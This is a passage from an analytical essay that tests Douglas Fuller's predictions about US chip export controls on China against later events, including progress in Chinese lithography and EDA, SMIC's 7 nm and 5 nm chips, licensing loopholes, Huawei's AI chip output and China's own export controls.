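Here k₁ is a factor for how much blur the chipmaker can tolerate. The oldest relevant machines, called i-line, use 365 nm light. Most deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced work use 193 nm light, and the best of them put water between the lens and the wafer, which increases the effective lens size. These immersion machines can print features of about 38 nm, and a fab can use them to make what the industry calls 7 nm chips by exposing the same layer several times. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light, so they can print much finer patterns in one exposure.

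China's best-known lithography company is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). According to reports in 2021, SMEE was going to deliver a 28 nm machine, and according to new reports in 2023, it would do so by the end of that year. Fuller advised caution about the new reports because the machine promised in 2021 had never reached the open market. He said the company had built only demonstration machines in its laboratory. He slightly understated SMEE's record, since CSET credits it with 4 percent of world sales of i-line machines. But across all kinds of lithography, China still had only 0.2 percent of the world market in 2025.

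In 2023 Fuller wrote that China would need, at a minimum, an immersion machine ready for use in a fab, and that SMEE seemed to be years away from one. Less than three years later, a different company started making them. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported this in July 2026, and Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified the company as Aishengna, in Shanghai. Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers expected to include SMIC, Hua Hong (which Fuller spells "Huahong") and CXMT.

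"Mass production" overstates this. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that ASML makes about 130 machines a year, and Reuters' source expected the Chinese machine to need further testing. China will not have met Fuller's minimum until a fab uses the machine to make chips in quantity. But China is much closer than he expected, and even a mediocre immersion machine would be valuable to SMIC if the Dutch government stopped ASML from servicing the ones SMIC already has.

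SMEE now claims that more than 90 percent of the key components in its wafer-fab machines are Chinese and that the machines are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). After the promises of 2021 and 2023, customers need to confirm the claim. If it is true, the estimate that an all-Chinese 90 nm fab would not be possible before 2026 was about right.

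EUV machines are further off. China has a prototype, but James reports that it has produced no chips. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which is only one part of a machine. ASML's commercial machines use 250 watts or more, and a weaker source needs longer exposures, so the machine processes fewer wafers an hour. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the start-up's system three to five years from mass production, which would mean 2029 at the earliest.

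### Design software since 2020

Chinese EDA vendors have also grown from almost nothing. Empyrean's 2024 revenue of about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) was more than twice the 2019 sales of all Chinese vendors combined. In March 2023, Huawei announced that it and its Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nm and above. This was an important step for a company that had lost its legal supply of design tools, but the announced range did not cover Huawei's own phone chip that year, which was a 7 nm design.

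In late May 2025, BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell EDA software to customers in China, whether or not the customer was on the Entity List. The three companies still had most of the Chinese market, so the requirement tested how far China depended on American tools. Washington withdrew it in early July as part of a trade truce in which China eased its restrictions on rare earths.

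The requirement lasted only six weeks, too short to do much damage, since design teams could keep using the software they already had. It was useful in bargaining only because Chinese designers could not simply switch to local tools. Four and a half years into Fuller's five-year timeframe, they still needed American tools for their most advanced digital chips. The episode also gave every Chinese design firm, including those unconnected to Huawei, a reason to start paying for a local alternative.

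## Whether foreign firms and governments would help China or the controls

China could not soon replace American machines and software by itself, so its prospects depended on help from abroad. In his 2021 essay, Fuller argued that the amount of help would depend on how many companies the controls covered.

### Why the number of targets matters

Fuller argues that a foundry would accept the expense and delay of a fab without American technology only to save a large amount of business.

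Controls on Huawei alone put little of a foundry's business at risk. Customers who leave Huawei buy phones and base stations from its rivals, which are free to use chips designed with American software and made on American machines. Those rivals then order their chips from the same foundry that supplied Huawei. Building a separate supply chain for "one declining customer", Fuller wrote, "fails any cost-benefit test".

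If controls instead covered a large part of Chinese industry, foreign suppliers would lose a whole market, and any company using American technology would have to worry that Washington might block its next sale. Fuller expected that both Chinese and foreign firms would then look for replacements.

TSMC's experience supports the first half of this. It stopped making chips for Huawei, one of its largest customers, in September 2020, and its revenue still rose by almost a fifth in 2021. But 2021 was a year of worldwide chip shortages, when a foundry could easily find other customers.

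### Foreign firms' plans

Some firms had already considered ways around the controls. On 5 May 2020 KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors that the company would consider moving more production to Southeast Asia. Industry insiders also told Fuller that American equipment makers had war-gamed the plan to equip a de-Americanised fab with tools from their own foreign plants and lithography machines from ASML.

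Fuller thought such moves could radically reduce China's technological dependence on the United States. That claim seems too strong for this plan, since the fab would still have needed machines, parts and servicing from American companies.

Synopsys, which makes chip design software, set up AMEDAC, a joint venture with a Chinese firm, in September 2019. Some people suspected that the venture was a way to supply Huawei. AMEDAC could sell tools to a front company for Huawei, and with two intermediaries, Synopsys could deny knowing about the sales. Fuller presents this as speculation and doubts that the scheme would be worth the legal risk after Washington tightened the rules in August 2020.

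Fuller's best evidence concerns Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese equipment maker. When the United States put the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018, American suppliers pulled out of its fab and Tokyo Electron made a show of staying. This made little difference because the fab could not run without the American machines. But Tokyo Electron then told other Chinese fabs that American equipment carried political risk, which Fuller called the best kind of sales pitch because it was true. American vendors told him in July 2019 that they had lost sales as a result.

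This evidence fits poorly with the 2021 argument. Fujian Jinhua was a single company, yet its listing helped Tokyo Electron, a Japanese rival of American firms, win sales from fabs that were not on the list. This may be because Tokyo Electron was selling machines it already made. A fab can switch to an existing product fairly cheaply, so American firms can lose sales even under narrow controls. Developing a new machine is much more expensive, so the number of customers matters a great deal in that case.

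### Fuller's policy advice and Biden's election

When Fuller advised Washington in 2020 to delist Huawei or license its suppliers, he thought the controls would add very little security. The United States already kept Huawei out of its own networks. For networks abroad, he cited telecom security experts who told him that six to ten countries, including China, Russia and North Korea, could hack any network.

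Fuller also opposed cutting China off from chip technology more generally. American firms would bear most of the cost, and Washington would struggle to justify punishing companies such as Alibaba and Baidu that designed chips for ordinary commercial reasons. Foundries might start working with a new design-software vendor as a precaution, and the American vendors would gradually lose the early access that their lead depends on.

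If the United States was determined to keep the newest process nodes out of Chinese fabs, Fuller recommended that it work with its allies and restrict only chipmaking equipment. Chinese firms could then still order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung, so fewer of them would have a reason to support a Chinese alternative.

Fuller worried less after Biden's election because he had expected much wider controls in a second Trump term. In September 2020, House Republicans had introduced a bill to deny China technology for chips at 45 nm and below, which would have covered chips more than a decade old. Biden's nominee for commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had criticised Huawei's listing before backing down under pressure from Republican senators. Fuller took her nomination as a sign that the new administration would not widen the controls and might grant many licences. He gave little weight to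 a report that a China hawk might run BIS, since the head of BIS answers to the commerce secretary.

### Subsidies abroad and Chinese demand

Foreign equipment makers would also be less inclined to help China if they had plenty of customers elsewhere. Fuller noted that TSMC planned to invest $25 billion to $28 billion in 2021 and Korean companies $18.9 billion, that the European Union had proposed spending up to €35 billion on advanced chipmaking, and that Congress was considering subsidies too. He thought orders for the new fabs would keep ASML busy enough that it could afford to lose some Chinese ones.

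Governments provided the subsidies, including the American CHIPS Act of 2022, but China became a more important customer for chipmaking equipment. According to SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, Chinese spending rose 29 percent in 2023 to $36.6 billion, or 34 percent of the world total. In 2024 it reached $49.6 billion, or 42 percent. In August 2023 Fuller was still citing a projection that Chinese spending would fall by about a third that year, reducing China's share of the world market to 20 percent.

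Chinese fabs were buying equipment early because they expected tighter controls, so some of these purchases replaced later ones. But for at least two years the controls made foreign equipment makers more dependent on China, the opposite of what Fuller had expected subsidies to do.

### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted equipment for any Chinese fab making logic chips at 16/14 nm or better, DRAM at 18 nm or better, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. Fuller had thought it unlikely that the administration would do this instead of listing more companies. The new policy aimed to keep China further behind the frontier than the one or two generations that earlier policy had tolerated.

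The 2021 argument implied that foreign firms should now have started looking for ways to replace American technology. Fuller's November 2023 reassessment suggests why many did not need to. BIS was approving licences very freely, so American equipment makers could keep selling to China.

Fuller draws part of his evidence from sales. Applied Materials and Lam Research sold less to China for nearly three quarters after the new rules, then their sales jumped in the third quarter of 2023. The rush to buy before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect does not explain a jump in American sales. A source close to the American equipment makers told Fuller that BIS was widely approving licences with little regard for its own technical standards. The sales figures alone would not prove this, since many of the machines may have gone to older fabs that needed no licence.

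One of the standards was also badly written. The rule covered lithography machines that could print features of 45 nm or smaller, but it told exporters to work out the size with a blur factor (k₁) of 0.35. For an immersion machine, with 193 nm light and a lens size of 1.35, this gives:

0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

On paper, the machine therefore fell outside the rule. In practice such machines can print 38 nm.

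### How SMIC made the Mate 60 Pro's chip

SMIC made the 7 nm chip for Huawei's 2023 phone, the Mate 60 Pro, at its advanced fab in Shanghai. Fuller calls this "a direct result of loose licensing", though his own account also describes much deception. SMIC ordered machines for its older fabs that could plausibly be used only in the Shanghai one. Supposedly independent vendors bought spare parts for it, and one of them was next to SMIC's Beijing fab. American prosecutors were also investigating whether Applied Materials had illegally shipped equipment to SMIC in 2021 and 2022.

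A licence to buy a machine also did not give SMIC permission to make Huawei's chips with it. Fuller said in an interview with Kuo (2023), in *The State of China's Semiconductor Industry*, that SMIC was highly likely to have broken American rules by making them. Loose licensing explains how SMIC got much of its equipment, but to make the chip SMIC also had to be willing to ignore the separate rule on Huawei.

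Raimondo promised to close the loopholes, and BIS revised the controls in October 2023. Fuller thought the revision made several loopholes worse. It narrowed the technical standards, let research fabs buy equipment, and in places covered only machines "designed for" advanced nodes instead of all those "capable of" such work. An industry source called the revision a "hot mess". It did tighten the controls on lithography, covering older immersion machines than the Dutch rule did. Washington also claimed authority over lithography machines with any American content, whereas the threshold had been 25 percent.

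### Fuller's two verdicts of 2023

Three months before this critical account, Fuller published a policy brief for the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production* (2023). It came out on 30 August. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* dates the launch of the Mate 60 Pro to the day before.

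The two texts agree that Chinese toolmakers were far from replacing foreign equipment at advanced nodes, but they conflict on what SMIC could buy. According to the DIIS brief, SMIC could not get advanced DUV machines or 11 types of American equipment that had no substitute, and it could not have its advanced machines serviced. The brief also ruled out smuggling as a solution. In November, Fuller described a fab that had bought American machines under licence and kept them running with grey-market parts. The brief had described the rules as written, and by November he had learned more about how BIS applied them.

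The brief's title is easier to defend, because Fuller says in the brief that the controls are meant to make advanced chips more expensive for China, which could always produce some inefficiently. By that standard, one 7 nm phone chip does not prove him wrong, but almost any control that caused some inconvenience would also count as a success.

### The three scenarios

In November 2023 Fuller set out what might happen next to SMIC and to the DRAM maker CXMT.

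| Scenario | SMIC | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | Falls back from 7 nm to 14 nm as its machines wear out | Probably fails to reach 18 nm |
| Some licensing | Keeps its 7 nm production and may expand it | Reaches 18 nm |
| Loose licensing | Expands much further | Expands much further |

Fuller thought strict controls or some licensing were much more likely than loose licensing, because Congress was watching and Raimondo had promised to tighten the controls. He also said SMIC might reach 5 nm with the machines it already had.

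In December 2025 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found that SMIC had made Huawei's newest phone chip with a 5 nm-class process, though it was less dense than TSMC's or Samsung's 5 nm. CXMT had reached about 16 nm by early 2025. China's technical progress therefore went somewhat beyond the middle scenario, even though the controls had become stricter by then.

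The Dutch government took over the licensing of the older immersion machines in September 2024. That December the Biden administration restricted more tools for making advanced chips with older lithography, and extended American rules to equipment made abroad. Fuller explains the second change in his chapter of *Understanding China's Export Controls*, a 2026 report by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues for the Dutch government's China Knowledge Network. American firms had been able to sell equipment from their Southeast Asian plants without a licence, which encouraged them to move production there, much as KLA had suggested in 2020. The new rule closed this route but exempted equipment made in Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

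In 2021, Fuller based his argument on what foreign firms would want to do and left out what their governments would allow. Tokyo Electron and ASML had strong commercial reasons to fill the gaps that American firms left, but their governments, under American pressure, stopped them from selling some of the most important machines to China.

### Huawei's AI chips

Huawei also needs SMIC's advanced production for its Ascend processors, which compete with Nvidia's AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, well above Kessler's upper estimate.

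In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Fuller had thought the 2020 rules left open this sort of indirect purchase.

Washington is still trying to close such routes for finished chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk of diversion to China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the rule came in the week of a planned visit by Trump to China and amid disagreement within his administration about selling American chips abroad. By Fuller's reasoning, the rule gives buyers in five more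 countries a motive to look for non-American chips. Huawei would need spare chips to supply them.

### Whether the controls backfire

Critics argue that the controls created the competition they were meant to prevent. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says that China responded with an all-out effort to develop its own chip technology and end its dependence on foreign sources. Fabs' purchases provide the best support for this. At state-controlled GTA, foreign suppliers' share of etching purchases fell by 45 percentage points between 2021 and the first ten months of 2022, according to Fuller's bank data. At Huahong, Lam Research's share fell by 9.2 points and Tokyo Electron's by 11.1. Lam and other foreign suppliers worried that the controls were giving Chinese rivals an opening.

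Nearly all of those ten months fell before the controls of 7 October 2022. Chinese fabs were therefore switching to local equipment while the main American controls still applied to named companies, a period when Fuller had expected little cooperation with Beijing's plans. He had underestimated how far the Chinese government could push fabs to switch, and perhaps how much the fabs feared being named next.

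Defenders of the controls reply that China would have done all this anyway. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that the Big Fund and the government's plans for self-sufficiency in chips are several years older than the controls (FDD 2025). The point is weaker for equipment, which the fund largely neglected until 2019.

Fuller himself makes a better case that the controls hold China back. He writes in the DIIS brief that American restrictions on satellite technology helped create a Chinese satellite industry, but that other countries were willing to sell China the technology and satellites suited large state enterprises. Almost all chip equipment comes from three countries, which all now restrict its export, and Chinese toolmakers have little contact with the leading chipmakers abroad. In a survey he cites, 97 percent of respondents expected Chinese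 toolmakers to break through in non-critical equipment within three years, but only 3 percent expected this in critical equipment. A year later, in *From broad unilateralism to narrow multilateralism in semiconductor chip controls* (2024), Fuller saw "significant success" in limiting the expansion of China's advanced chipmaking for the next decade.

Each side has evidence from a different part of the industry. Chinese toolmakers have gained customers at older nodes much faster than they would have without the controls, while a shortage of foreign machines still limits how many advanced chips China can make. The two sides mainly disagree about whether success at older nodes will carry over to advanced ones. Fuller thought it would help very little, and he opposed extending the controls to mature nodes as "excessively punitive". China's new immersion lithography machines will be the most important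 test of his view, since SMIC could use them to expand advanced production without ASML.

### China's own export controls

In 2021 Fuller measured China's leverage mainly by its purchases, but China has since made much more use of its exports as leverage. It had passed an Export Control Law in 2020, and Qiao-Franco and colleagues describe its restrictions of October 2025, which included rare-earth processing technology, as a turning point. Foreign governments had been used to thinking of China as a target of export controls. In November 2025 China suspended the October restrictions for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. New foreign fabs do not reduce this kind of leverage, because they also need the materials China exports.

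Fuller finds little sign that Chinese companies shape these policies. In March 2020 Huawei's Eric Xu suggested that Beijing might retaliate against American makers of 5G chips, but the commerce ministry had announced plans for a blacklist of foreign firms ten months earlier. The drone maker DJI did act before the state when it suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. China's main controls on drone exports followed in September 2023.

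Fuller is more worried that companies will come to like the controls. The Chinese toolmaker NAURA, for example, could get rare earths more cheaply than its foreign rivals. His source is an item on a Chinese investment website, and he does not say how much of a toolmaker's spending goes on rare earths. If he is right, Chinese toolmakers gain from American controls, which remove their competitors, and also from Chinese controls, which raise their competitors' costs. They would have little reason to join foreign companies in asking for freer trade.

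Fuller therefore advises the Dutch government to publicise ASML's commitment to the Chinese market, which might reassure Beijing and slow the search for alternatives. He gave Washington similar advice in 2020. But SMIC's advanced fab uses ASML's immersion machines, so the sales that reassure Beijing can also help SMIC make the chips that the controls are supposed to stop China from making.
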